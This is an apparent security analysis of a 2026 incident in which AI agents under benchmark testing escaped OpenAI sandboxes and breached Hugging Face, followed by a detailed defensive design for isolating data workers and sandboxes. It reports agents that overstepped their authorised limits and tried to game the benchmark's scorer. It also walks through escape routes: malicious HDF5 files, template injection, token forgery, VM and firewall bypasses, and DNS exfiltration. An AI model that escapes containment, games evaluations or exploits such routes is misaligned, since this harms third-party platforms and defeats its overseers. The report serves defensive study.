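Commentators disagree about what the July intrusion mainly showed. Hugging Face initially described it as a security failure. It named flaws in its data processing as the root cause and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. On this view, the weaknesses were ordinary, but attackers could now exploit them faster and more persistently.

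Much of the evidence supports this. Inside Hugging Face, the agents relied mostly on weaknesses like those Wiz's researchers used against AI platforms in 2024. SANS Internet Storm Center called the techniques mundane and argued that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing how they work. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks compares the agents to a tireless burglar who tries a thousand door handles at once.

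The number of attempts matters even when each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose each attempt to get past some defence has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding. This rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. An attempt then fails with probability 0.9998, and 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.9998^100, or about 98 percent, so the intruder has about a 2 percent chance of getting in. With 17,600 attempts, roughly the number of actions Hugging Face recovered, that chance rises to about 97 percent, and the intruder succeeds between three and four times on average.

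Real attempts are not independent, although this calculation assumes they are. If a method fails because Hugging Face has blocked it, repeating it will not help. Many of the 17,600 actions were also preparation. If only one in a hundred had been a different attempt to get in, there would have been 176 attempts, and the chance of success would be about 3.5 percent. On the other hand, the agents learned from their failures and told one another what worked, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. The calculation therefore shows only that a defence that nearly always holds against a person making a hundred attempts may not hold against a large group of agents, and it cannot show how likely the July intrusion was.

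Speed and volume do not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face at all. They are also a poor description of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents needed previously unknown flaws in the package proxy.

### The case that isolation was neglected

Some outside critics think the attacker's novelty distracts from an old mistake. SANS Internet Storm Center calls OpenAI's sandbox escape "a classic containment failure" and argues that companies should isolate AI tests as they isolate malware under study, with no access to the internet or working credentials. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told SC Media that systems for processing datasets receive almost no security scrutiny because companies regard them as routine infrastructure.

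The best argument for this explanation is that it covers every case, whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's agents could write to a shared server that could fetch things from the internet. Irregular's tests were online, which nobody had properly checked. AISI gave its agents open internet access because that had seemed safe with earlier models. Anthropic now considers its models' behaviour misaligned, but still believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

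The charge of neglect is not equally fair to everyone, though. Hugging Face had guarded against malicious model files and server-side request forgery, and OpenAI had fully patched its proxy before the agents got out through a zero-day vulnerability. AISI could have cut off the internet, but it would have learned less from its test about what the models could do in a real attack.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Cotra wants common standards to keep developers from training models that are motivated to cheat.

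### The case that the agents were misaligned

OpenAI first said, as quoted by SANS Internet Storm Center, that the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. OpenAI later added that training had reinforced the agents' unauthorised cooperation. If this is right, the incident involved a new kind of attacker, a large group of cooperating agents that no person had told to attack.

The strongest evidence is that the agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and saw none that decided the attack on Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

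A few agents acted on such doubts. One recognised that the datasets were malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third found a way to send email from the staging machine and considered asking a dataset's owner for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). It asked the other agents for permission first. So the models could recognise ethical limits, but this rarely stopped them from joining the attack.

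In July the SANS Internet Storm Center cautioned that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safety refusals for the test, so the results showed little about their behaviour in ordinary use. It added that a story about a dangerously capable model might also be good marketing. Hugging Face's records and the outside investigators have since confirmed the main events, which weakens the concern about marketing. On the reduced refusals, Wijk and colleagues understood that neither model was a version trained only to be helpful. The cybersecurity filters that OpenAI had switched off would probably have stopped much of the attack, but they do not determine what a model tries to do.

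Similar behaviour at other companies also makes it harder to blame one unusual model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

How much this explanation matters to an organisation depends partly on what it controls. A company that trains models can change both their behaviour and the environment they run in. A platform like Hugging Face cannot control how other people's agents behave, so the weaknesses in its own systems matter more to it.

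### Benchmark answers or the scorer

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal test answers. SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that OpenAI's model had cheated by hacking "the place that held the answer key", and The Decoder reported the same motive.

Wijk and colleagues found a more complicated cause. Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated the secrets they were supposed to capture. More than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, they could therefore produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the benchmark's check for the assigned flaw to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to make the scorer accept such answers. The investigators considered the Hugging Face attack an "offshoot" of this work. The agents hoped that records of other models' attempts,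 stored on the site, would show how the scorer worked.

Cotra told Axios that the agents were like students who steal an answer key and then search for the surveillance footage that might expose them.

The investigators had AI agents sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 UTC on 11 July. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
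|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents had to choose a main motive, they picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The two overlap, because a record of a successful attempt might show both the solution and how the scorer treated it. The exact shares are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely, but the agents' earlier messages also suggest that they wanted to understand the scorer.

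Some agents had no clear plan. JAN183411, which ran the first command on a Hugging Face worker, reasoned that old logs might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed. PHASEONE[big], which had taken over PHASEONE10841's work, hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest after the other agents found no connection.

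The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they feared, so according to Wijk and colleagues they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Keeping solutions off Hugging Face might have removed their reason to attack it if they had wanted only the answers. But they wanted to know how their work would be judged, so any site that might hold records of earlier tests could have become a target.

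## Isolating the machines that process outside data

A platform that accepts uploads from anyone can control what happens when its machines open the files, though not who sends them or why. The safest rule is to treat opening an uploaded file like running a stranger's program, even if the file seems to hold only measurements.

*Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) argues that companies restrict build servers, the machines that compile and test their software, because everyone knows they run code, but treat the same risk in a data pipeline as ordinary processing. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that build systems get almost no scrutiny either. The July attack gives his view some support, because the agents also got a program to run on one of Hugging Face's build machines.

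*HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) reviews the risks of the HDF5 format and the software around it. Only one of its 14 findings is rated "Critical", and it describes Hugging Face's situation in July, in which a service that can read sensitive files on its own disk follows file locations chosen by an uploader. The report recommends that any service with this exposure contain it within 24 hours of discovery. The HDF Group's summary of the audit, *HDF5 beyond the file*, concludes that "HDF5 input is not necessarily inert data".

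### The layers of an isolated data worker

The platform first decides which formats its workers will open. CSV and Parquet files hold values and a description of how they are arranged, so they are good candidates. Pickle files and loading scripts contain instructions, so workers should refuse them. HDF5 is harder to classify because, while most files hold only data, some point to other files or need plugins, extra programs that the library loads to read them. TensorFlow 2.17.0 looked for these plugins in a location it did not control, and an attacker with limited access to the computer could use this to gain more access.

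A plain format still needs software to read it, and that software has bugs. Heber and Pourmal found that older versions of the HDF5 library repeatedly used sizes, counts and positions from a file without checking them, which can corrupt the program's memory. They also list checks that may exist only in test versions of the library, not in the released one. The remaining layers therefore have to work even when an attacker uses a file to take control of the program that opens it.

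A worker should read the uploader's settings as text and never evaluate them. If a field should contain a position in a file, the worker should accept only digits. Jinja2's restricted mode is not enough protection, because people have found ways out of it. OSV's *Jinja has a sandbox breakout through indirect reference to format method* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let anyone who controlled a template run any Python code. Other AI tools have had template injection flaws like Hugging Face's. Jupyter Enterprise Gateway, which starts programmers' notebooks on clusters, had one before version 3.3.0, and OSV's *Jupyter Enterprise Gateway* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

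Some owners of large collections have good reasons to use formulas. They can run the formulas on their own computers and upload the results. This makes the settings longer but leaves nothing for the worker to calculate.

The worker should also open only files that belong to the uploaded dataset. The HDF Group recommends listing an HDF5 file's outside references without following them, and rejecting external raw storage unless a service needs it. It recommends the same policy for plugins, and for external links and virtual datasets, which let one HDF5 file draw on another. Blocking only the feature the agents used would leave the others available to attackers.

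Dataset workers usually hold credentials because they fetch the upload and store the result themselves. A safer design gives both jobs to a separate program, a dispatcher, which copies the uploaded files to the worker without opening them and collects the output afterwards. The worker then needs no database password, storage key or platform token. Chizhik explains that workers end up with too many rights because a worker may need to read from storage, write to a monitoring system and contact a registry, and one set of credentials is easier to manage than several.

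The operator also has to remove the credentials that the worker gets from its environment. The worker should have no Kubernetes service account token, and the network should block its access to the metadata service. This block must be enforced outside the worker, unlike Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses, which was part of the datasets library. A worker that receives its files from a dispatcher needs no outbound network access.

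Each job then runs in its own micro virtual machine, which the platform deletes afterwards so that one upload can't leave anything behind for the next. OSV's *Datasets Symlink-following Arbitrary File Write via Extractor.extract()* (2026) describes a flaw of this type in Hugging Face's datasets library. Where several users or jobs share a cache, an attacker can prepare it so that unpacking someone else's archive overwrites a file of the attacker's choice. A new machine doesn't contain the attacker's changes. The machine should also have limits on memory and time, because a small file can declare an enormous table. Heber and Pourmal describe a Keras flaw in which the software tried to reserve as much memory as the file declared, until it ran out.

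The last layer of isolation limits what a worker can output. The July workers could publish directly to the platform, but an isolated worker can return only one result to the dispatcher, such as a table of up to 100 rows. The dispatcher checks the result's size, columns and types, and attaches it to the dataset it came from.

### The July datasets in this design

One of Hugging Face's two malicious datasets contained an HDF5 file that pointed to the worker's private files, and the other had a formula where the worker expected a number. The table shows the likely result if each layer had been the only one in place.

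| Layer | HDF5 dataset | Dataset with a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formats only | The worker refuses the file | The worker refuses the descriptor |
| Settings read as text | No effect, since the false location was probably inside the data file | The worker reports an invalid number |
| No outside references | The worker reports a forbidden location | No effect, if the listed files belong to the dataset |
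| No secrets, cluster identity or metadata service | The preview shows a private file with no credentials in it | The code runs but finds no credentials |
| One micro virtual machine per job | The preview still shows whatever secrets the machine holds | The code cannot reach the node or other jobs without a further escape |
| Checked output | The stolen text passes as ordinary rows | The code can return only rows for its own preview |

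Running the worker inside a micro virtual machine would not have stopped the HDF5 attack, because the attack did not involve escaping the worker. If the operator had put the same passwords in the virtual machine's environment, the agents would still have read them. Only the format rule, the ban on outside references and the removal of credentials would have prevented the theft. Of these, only removing credentials works without anticipating how a file might be used in an attack.

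The output check is weakest here because the uploader decides what a dataset contains, and a row of stolen text can have the same type and length as a row of real text. An intruder who can run code in the worker could also use the preview as a slow command channel, uploading a new dataset for each instruction and reading the answer on the dataset's page. The slowness might not have discouraged the July agents, which had 14 accounts and were patient. But they would have gained little, because every answer would have come from a machine that held only their own upload.

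The heap over-read that the agents found on 11 July would also have got through most of the layers if a platform still accepted HDF5. The worker would have returned part of its memory as rows, but with one job per machine, that memory would hold nothing from other users.

Two more serious failures would still be possible. In the first, an intruder who controls the worker could attack the software that runs the micro virtual machine. Firecracker withstood Trail of Bits' short test, but an attacker using a public upload service can try as many times as the platform allows.

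The other failure is an attack on the programs that read the worker's output. For large datasets the worker produces a Parquet copy, which other services open when a visitor searches the data. A compromised worker could use a malformed Parquet file to attack those services, which may well hold credentials. To guard against this, the dispatcher can accept only a very simple format from the worker and have a trusted program write the Parquet file, or the search service can run under the same restrictions as the worker. Either choice adds work for every dataset.

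### Hugging Face's changes and the current defaults

Hugging Face closed both entry points, Elastic confirms. According to noze, the company also blocked every pod in the cluster from reaching the metadata service after the intrusion. Wiz had recommended this in 2024. *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) adds that the service connecting staff to the clusters now has a separate credential for each cluster.

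These changes cover the settings, the outside references and part of the cluster identity. Neither Hugging Face's first notice nor Callahan's list mentions a separate virtual machine for each job or workers that hold no secrets. Hugging Face may have made such changes without announcing them. If it hasn't, another file-disclosure flaw could expose the workers' new credentials, as the HDF5 dataset exposed the old ones.

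Hugging Face's datasets library no longer runs loading scripts. But OSV's *Datasets Path Traversal via Unsanitized file_name Metadata* (2026), which covers the flaw that INCIBE also described, lists every version up to 5.0.0 as affected, and the archive flaw affects the same versions. Hugging Face's developers have repaired both flaws in the source code, but users are protected only after they install a release that includes the repairs. The library also runs on users' own computers, where users who open a malicious dataset have none of the layers described above unless they build them.

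Keras has a safe mode that is meant to prevent a model file from running code. Heber and Pourmal report that affected versions ran code embedded in older HDF5 model files even with safe mode on. PyTorch's default limit on pickle functions is stricter, although users can turn it off.

The HDF5 library probably still follows external references by default. The HDF Group has proposed a mode for untrusted files, but its audit, which covers evidence up to 27 August 2026, lists none of the proposed measures as adopted. For now, each service has to add its own check. Platforms that run models for customers have even fewer options. Replicate, for example, accepts whole container images, so it cannot restrict uploads to plain data and has to rely on the layers of isolation around the program.

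### Scanning, signatures, pinned versions and provenance

Scanning a file before opening it takes few resources, and it catches known malware and pickle files that call well-known dangerous functions. It would probably have missed the July HDF5 dataset, which was a valid file with no code in it. A scanner could look for external references, but this would amount to enforcing the ban on outside references, and the rule would have to be in place before the attack.

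There is no reliable published detection rate for scanners. JFrog and malspark have counted malicious models on Hugging Face, but their counts depend on what each company considered malicious, and nobody knows how many malicious files each scan missed. The known misses are more informative than these counts. They came from an incomplete list of dangerous functions and from damaged files.

A scanner also opens files from strangers, so without the same isolation as a dataset worker it can be compromised, as one was in Anthropic's PyPI incident.

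A digital signature proves that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It can reveal a substituted file, but an attacker can also sign a malicious dataset. In July the agents uploaded datasets through real users' accounts, so if Hugging Face had automatically signed their uploads, the signatures would have been valid. A key kept on each owner's computer would have been harder to misuse, since the agents had stolen only access tokens. But a platform open to newcomers can hardly require such a signature on every file.

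Signatures and fingerprints work better for the platform's own software, because the operator knows in advance what it should contain. After the intrusion, fingerprints helped Hugging Face show that the agents had not altered the software it publishes.

Pinning means choosing one exact version of a dataset, model or program and refusing newer ones until somebody has checked them. It protects against a harmless file that turns malicious later. For example, two of the models in malspark's report became dangerous only after a late edit, so anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the dangerous one. Pinning doesn't protect a platform's worker from a new upload, because there is no earlier version to keep.

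Pinning a program to one version is useful only if someone regularly updates the pinned version, because old versions keep their flaws. For example, users who stay on an old version of the datasets library for its loading scripts also keep the file-name flaw and the archive flaw.

Provenance records describe who made a file, from what sources and with which software. Of these measures, they are the most useful against data poisoning, because a poisoned file may look normal and buyers of training data want to know where it came from. In July, a simple record of the uploader would have identified 14 people who had done nothing wrong. But once Hugging Face knew that a token was stolen, it could have used a record of everything created with that token to find the other malicious datasets directly.

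### Costs and objections

Stricter rules break some older datasets. Removing loading scripts, for example, broke CoNLL-2003. Banning external storage would affect the scientists who rely on it. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks the maintainers of viewers and converters which protections would help them without breaking valid uses, and which behaviours a mode for untrusted files should allow. Heber and Pourmal describe how versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the HDF5 library are too strict, rejecting some files that the format's specification permits.

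This objection is fairly easy to answer for a public platform. A dataset that the worker will not open loses its preview, but visitors can still download it, and its owner can do a one-time conversion to Parquet. Conversion is harder for datasets whose owners no longer maintain them, because somebody else has to make and check the converted copy.

Chizhik raises a stronger objection: people put code in data loaders on purpose, so that researchers can share their preparation steps along with the data and others can repeat an experiment without rewriting the program. As a compromise, Chizhik suggests that a team list all the loaders and templates it uses, permit those it maintains itself, and block the rest. Chizhik estimates that people will bypass the list within two weeks if it blocks normal work. This approach suits a company that processes data for its own staff, but Hugging Face could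 not maintain such a list for everyone who uploads. A permitted program would also still need isolation, because a malicious file can exploit its bugs.

Slower previews are a smaller problem. If a Firecracker machine takes 0.3 seconds to start and the job takes 30, starting the machine adds 1 percent to the job's time. Visitors would not notice the delay, because Hugging Face prepares its previews in advance. People who want to search CSV or Parquet data may not need the platform's workers. Since May 2024, according to DuckDB (2026), its database program has been able to query datasets on Hugging Face without downloading them first. The program runs on the user's own machine, so that machine does the work and bears the risk of reading a stranger's file.

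The computing cost is harder to estimate. Based on DeepSeek's figures, micro virtual machines could need four times as many nodes as containers. The difference is probably smaller for dataset workers. DeepSeek's sandboxes are mostly idle, so memory limits how many fit on a machine. A worker converting a large file keeps the processor busy and would fill much of a node with either kind of isolation. Operators on rented cloud servers may also have to change their machines, as Amazon's team would have.

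If a platform saved money by using micro virtual machines only for complicated formats such as HDF5 and left CSV and Parquet in containers, attackers would look for a flaw in the Parquet software, and agents could keep looking for a long time. Removing the credentials from the workers needs hardly any extra computing, so a platform with a limited budget can do it first, for every format. The expense is mostly engineers' time to rewrite the service so that a dispatcher fetches the files and stores the results.

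## Isolating sandboxes and the clusters behind them

A dataset worker can work without credentials or outbound access, but an agent's sandbox usually can't, because the agent may have to install software, call a language model or upload its results. Every connection an operator allows is a possible way out. In July 2026 the agents at OpenAI got out through the package proxy, which every sandbox needed. An operator should therefore expect any one boundary to fail at some point, and arrange the others so that an intruder gains little when it does.

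### Virtual machines, and a flaw underneath them

Containers are weak mainly because they share the host's kernel. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI used a published kernel flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers and take over the machine it ran on. If that container had run inside its own micro virtual machine, the same attack would at first have given them only the virtual machine's kernel. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for any code from its models that it considers high-risk or untrusted. That rule would not cover Artifactory, which was a supplier's product, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes depend on.

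Virtual machines have flaws too. Trail of Bits showed this for ordinary ones in August, and the researcher Paulos Yibelo showed it for Firecracker in October, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The Firecracker flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes the packets that a virtual machine sends. A program inside the virtual machine could make the host alter a packet after checking it. The resulting error let the program read the host's memory and eventually run code as the host's administrator.

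Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days with an automated system that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent less than $700 on the model. The team was taking part in Vercel's $1 million challenge, which invited attacks on the micro virtual machines and network controls of its sandbox product. Vercel confirmed that the flaw could leak host memory on its production machines. The researchers achieved a full takeover only on their own computers, where Firecracker ran without its jailer, a companion program that removes most of Firecracker's rights on the host. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its own services.

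Only the host's operator can fix such a flaw, by installing a new kernel and restarting the machine. Linux's developers added the fix to the main kernel on 14 October, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their versions at the end of the month. Until those were ready, operators running SUSE or Ubuntu needed another barrier behind the virtual machine. ControlPlane recommends running untrusted code in a separate cloud account with no route to the internet or to the company's other networks. An agent that took over a host there would still have to find a way out of the account.

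### Why one network filter is not enough

An agent that can connect to any address can send out every file it can read, even without escaping its virtual machine. Sandbox companies therefore let customers list the destinations that a sandbox may contact. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel enforces such a list. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the micro virtual machine, so code inside cannot switch it off. For most connections, the firewall reads only the name of the requested site, which is visible at the start of an encrypted connection, and leaves the rest encrypted.

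Two months after that article, on 12 October, the security startup AIR published a way around the list. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the researchers connected from the sandbox to an approved server and presented a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity. Handling the certificate caused the approved server to send a request containing the stolen information to a machine that the attacker controlled. The sandbox never communicated with the attacker's machine, so the firewall had nothing to block.

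Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be old.

OpenAI's agents had got out in a similar way, through an approved connection from their sandboxes to Artifactory. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), operators usually judge each approved connection by what data could leave through it. They should also consider where the approved server can connect, because an agent that takes over the server can connect there too. In AIR's attack, the researchers did not even have to take over the approved server.

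DNS lookups can also leave a gap in a sandbox's isolation. The security company BeyondTrust found that code in the sandbox mode of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, could make DNS lookups despite a "no network access" setting. The lookups could carry commands in and data out, as they had in ChatGPT's sandbox. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, and Amazon replied that the lookups were intended, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Amazon advised customers who need complete isolation to filter lookups and use a stricter mode, which runs the sandbox inside a private network that the customer controls.

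OpenAI's answer is to put high-risk code behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and the other in the cluster that hosts it. The layers have to check different things, because a second copy of the same list would also have approved the traffic in AIR's attack. An outer layer is more useful if it also limits the services that sandboxes use. At OpenAI, for example, it could have allowed the package proxy to contact only a few software sites, so agents that misused the proxy could have reached only those sites.

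An outer layer of isolation cannot control an approved server that belongs to another company, as in AIR's attack. In that case, the operator can shorten the list of approved servers, close the connection before untrusted code runs, or keep secrets out of the sandbox so that a leak exposes little.

Neither layer helps much if an intruder can change it. OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers on 20 July, after agents had created some in its cloud account. It is also adding controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. ControlPlane says operators need separate rules for IPv6, because a filter written for the older IPv4 addresses may not cover it.

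### Package mirrors that runs can only read

A read-only package mirror cannot store agents' messages or fetch things from the internet for them. Staff choose the packages in advance, scan them, pin their exact versions and copy them to a server with no connection to the original sources, as ControlPlane recommends. Sandboxes can download from this server but cannot upload to it.

The ban on writing has to cover anything that one run can leave and another can find, including folder names. A proxy that fetches packages on request also changes with use, so its list of stored packages reveals what other agents have requested. A mirror that staff fill in advance avoids this because it looks the same to every run.

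The drawback is that staff can't always predict what an agent will need. Tuttle suggests opening access to package sites during a trusted setup step and removing it before the agent's code starts. Vercel's firewall lets an operator change the rules without restarting the sandbox, and Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar feature in its sandbox product. This works if the setup is trustworthy. Some packages run code while they install, so a malicious one could act while the connection is still open. The operator therefore still has to scan packages and pin their versions.

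### A separate, short-lived credential for each run

Cancelling OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential would have cut off harmless runs as well. If each run had had its own credential, responders could have used the server's records to identify the runs that were leaving messages and blocked only those. If each credential had also expired when its run ended, a copy on the message board would soon have been useless.

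Separate credentials would probably not have stopped the takeover of 26 June. GitLab explains that Artifactory read an account's rights from the token presented, and that its renewal function did not check the token's signature. An agent could therefore edit a token to claim administrator rights. A short-lived token for a single run might have been just as useful to the agent, but the record would have shown which run used it.

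Some companies keep the credential out of the sandbox. A program on the host intercepts each request to an approved service, adds the credential and sends the request on. To read an encrypted request, the program needs a certificate that the sandbox trusts. Cloudflare creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside, so that code in the sandbox cannot use the key to impersonate other sites. An operator can also limit the credential to certain kinds of request. Tuttle gives the example of a sandbox that can submit results to a service but cannot read anything else from it.

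This stops an agent from copying a key, but the program that adds the key can also have flaws. Docker Sandboxes, a product for AI coding agents, worked this way when Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that it could send keys to destinations nobody had approved. A change to a third-party add-on could cause this without a new request for the user's permission. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. Docker released a fix on 30 November. Giving a key narrow permissions limits the damage from such a flaw, wherever the operator keeps the key.

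### Controls inside the cluster

An intruder who gets past the sandbox then looks for cluster functions to exploit. At Hugging Face, the most useful of these was the ability to create a privileged pod, which an admission rule could have blocked. The rule ControlPlane recommends also blocks pods that mount the node's disk, automatically receive a service account token, or run an image not pinned to an exact version. Hugging Face has announced stricter admission controls since the intrusion.

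An admission rule against privileged pods needs exceptions, because storage drivers and some monitoring tools run as privileged pods. The operator has to limit each exception to the part of the cluster where that tool runs. The rule is most useful early in an attack, because an attacker who has become a cluster administrator can usually remove it before creating a privileged pod. At OpenAI, the agents were already administrators when they created theirs.

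Hugging Face now has a different credential for each cluster, but an operator also has to store such credentials separately. If Hugging Face had kept an administrator's key for each cluster in the same secret as the other 136, the agents would have obtained them all with one request.

Operators can keep a signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request and never releases the key. If Artifactory's key had been in one, the agents that became administrators at OpenAI on 19 July could not have found a copy and would have had to take control of a program allowed to request signatures.

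*Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2022), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends running pods with as few privileges as possible, separating networks and blocking pods from the metadata service. Hugging Face's pods could still reach that service four years later. SecureLayer7, a security company, observes that operators rarely allow this access deliberately.

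The guidance also lists insiders among the common sources of compromise, and agents that start inside a company's research network are in a similar position. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The term means giving a model more access or freedom than its task requires. ControlPlane also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached conclusions similar to ControlPlane's in research on agents that cheat in tests. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to treat each agent as a privileged insider with defined limits.

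### The stages at Hugging Face and the controls that would break them

The table covers the Hugging Face intrusion from the point where agents could run commands on a worker. "Missing" means the control was absent or did not cover the route the agents took.

| Stage | Weakness | Control that breaks it | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | The worker held lasting passwords and could reach the metadata service | Keep credentials outside the worker and block the metadata service | Missing |
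| Control of the node | A storage driver's account could create privileged pods | A rule that rejects privileged pods | Missing |
| Movement to other clusters | One credential gave administrator rights on many clusters | A separate identity for each cluster, stored separately | Missing |
| Forging of identities | The cluster's secrets included a signing key | A signing key held in hardware | Missing |
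| Changes to the cloud account | The agents held the node's cloud credentials | Permissions limited to what a node needs | Held |
| Command channel | Workers could exchange data with public websites | No outbound access, enforced outside the worker | Missing |
| Removal of data | A reusable key let new machines join the internal network | Single-use keys, and approved addresses for each store of data | Missing for source code, held for the main database |
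| Any stage | Staff did not receive an urgent alert | Decoy credentials that call staff when somebody uses them | Untested |

Most of the missing controls concern permissions that Hugging Face could have narrowed without buying new equipment.

The table omits micro virtual machines because they would not have stopped any of these stages on their own. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials and the cluster's normal functions, and never attacked the kernel. A worker inside a virtual machine could also have reached those credentials and functions if its network rules had allowed it.

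### Decoys and a way to stop the runs

Lee, writing for SANS, recommends fake credentials, fake package servers and whole fake clusters, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. If one of the secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July had been a decoy, it could have alerted staff as soon as an agent tried to use it. OpenAI is now adding such traps to its research systems.

The effect of decoys on a group of agents is hard to predict. An agent that recognised one could warn others on a message board, but the first use of the decoy would already have raised the alarm.

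Operators can also set alarms on rare actions. Elastic recommends watching the cluster's records for requests for new service account tokens, bulk reading of secrets and the creation of privileged pods. It also lists signs that an intruder is an agent, such as repeating an action seconds after it succeeded or following a skilled attack with a pointless command. Elastic advises using these signs only as supporting evidence, since an ordinary faulty script can behave the same way.

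An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it. The tool OpenAI is building would let responders halt all runs that share a task, agent type or kind of work. ControlPlane recommends that the on-call engineer have authority to shut down machines, close network routes and cancel a run's credentials, but save a copy of the machine for investigators first. Lee thinks a named person should be responsible for each agent, with permission to shut it down agreed in advance.

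Staff need to practise using such a tool, because a stop command can miss runs that nobody has recorded, as with the model that OpenAI found still in use on 29 July. A drill would start harmless runs across the company, give the stop command and count how many were still working after a few minutes. Recording the exact version of the model with each run, as ControlPlane advises, would make it easier to find any that the command missed.

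### What OpenAI has changed and what it plans

OpenAI published its plans on 26 August 2026 in its technical report and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The technical report lists nearly all the security measures under "Changes made", although many were unfinished. The table sorts the main measures by how OpenAI described their progress.

| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
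|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code from models | Required |
| Removal of Artifactory from research sandboxes | Done |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content | In force |
| Monitoring of written reasoning in training and tests where models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
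| Round-the-clock calls to staff for the most severe alerts | In place |
| Tighter outbound access across all research clusters | Under way |
| Isolation or replacement of the services that sandboxes share | Under way |
| Decoys and additional sensors on host machines | Under way |
| A tool to halt all tests of one kind | In development |
| Automatic shutdown of a test when nobody answers an alert | In development |
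| Continuous attacks on its own systems by OpenAI's agents | In development, after first assessments by staff |

The systems may not yet have met the requirement for virtual machines. The summary says OpenAI was still implementing the more isolated sandboxes, and that some research was slowly resuming while other work waited for upgrades. These descriptions all come from OpenAI.

Removing Artifactory closes the route the agents used, but whatever now supplies packages could become another route, so the unfinished work on shared services still matters.

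### Testing the boundary and replaying an intrusion

A boundary that works today can later fail. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, each harmless alone. Other gaps, such as the missing network blocks on Amazon's sandboxes, are there from the start.

ControlPlane proposes a negative test to confirm that forbidden connections fail. The operator starts a machine identical to the agent's, with the same credentials, and tries to reach a public website, the metadata service and other addresses that should be blocked. Only a connection to the made-up target should succeed. ControlPlane recommends running these checks before and during each test of an agent, and checking that the names of made-up targets don't belong to real companies. The negative test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises before any model found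 it.

Negative tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to check. They would not have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory, because an ordinary package request would have worked and a direct connection to the internet would have failed, as intended. To find such flaws, an operator needs to arrange attacks on its own systems. Vercel's challenge shows how this can work, although the flaws found may be hard to fix and may also affect other companies. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly.

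An operator can test its current monitoring system by feeding it the records of a past intrusion in their original order and noting when staff would have received a call. OpenAI based its estimate of more than a day's warning on a test of its monitors against the July records. It also replayed some of the July runs through auto-review, a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but OpenAI did not publish the share of harmless actions it would have flagged.

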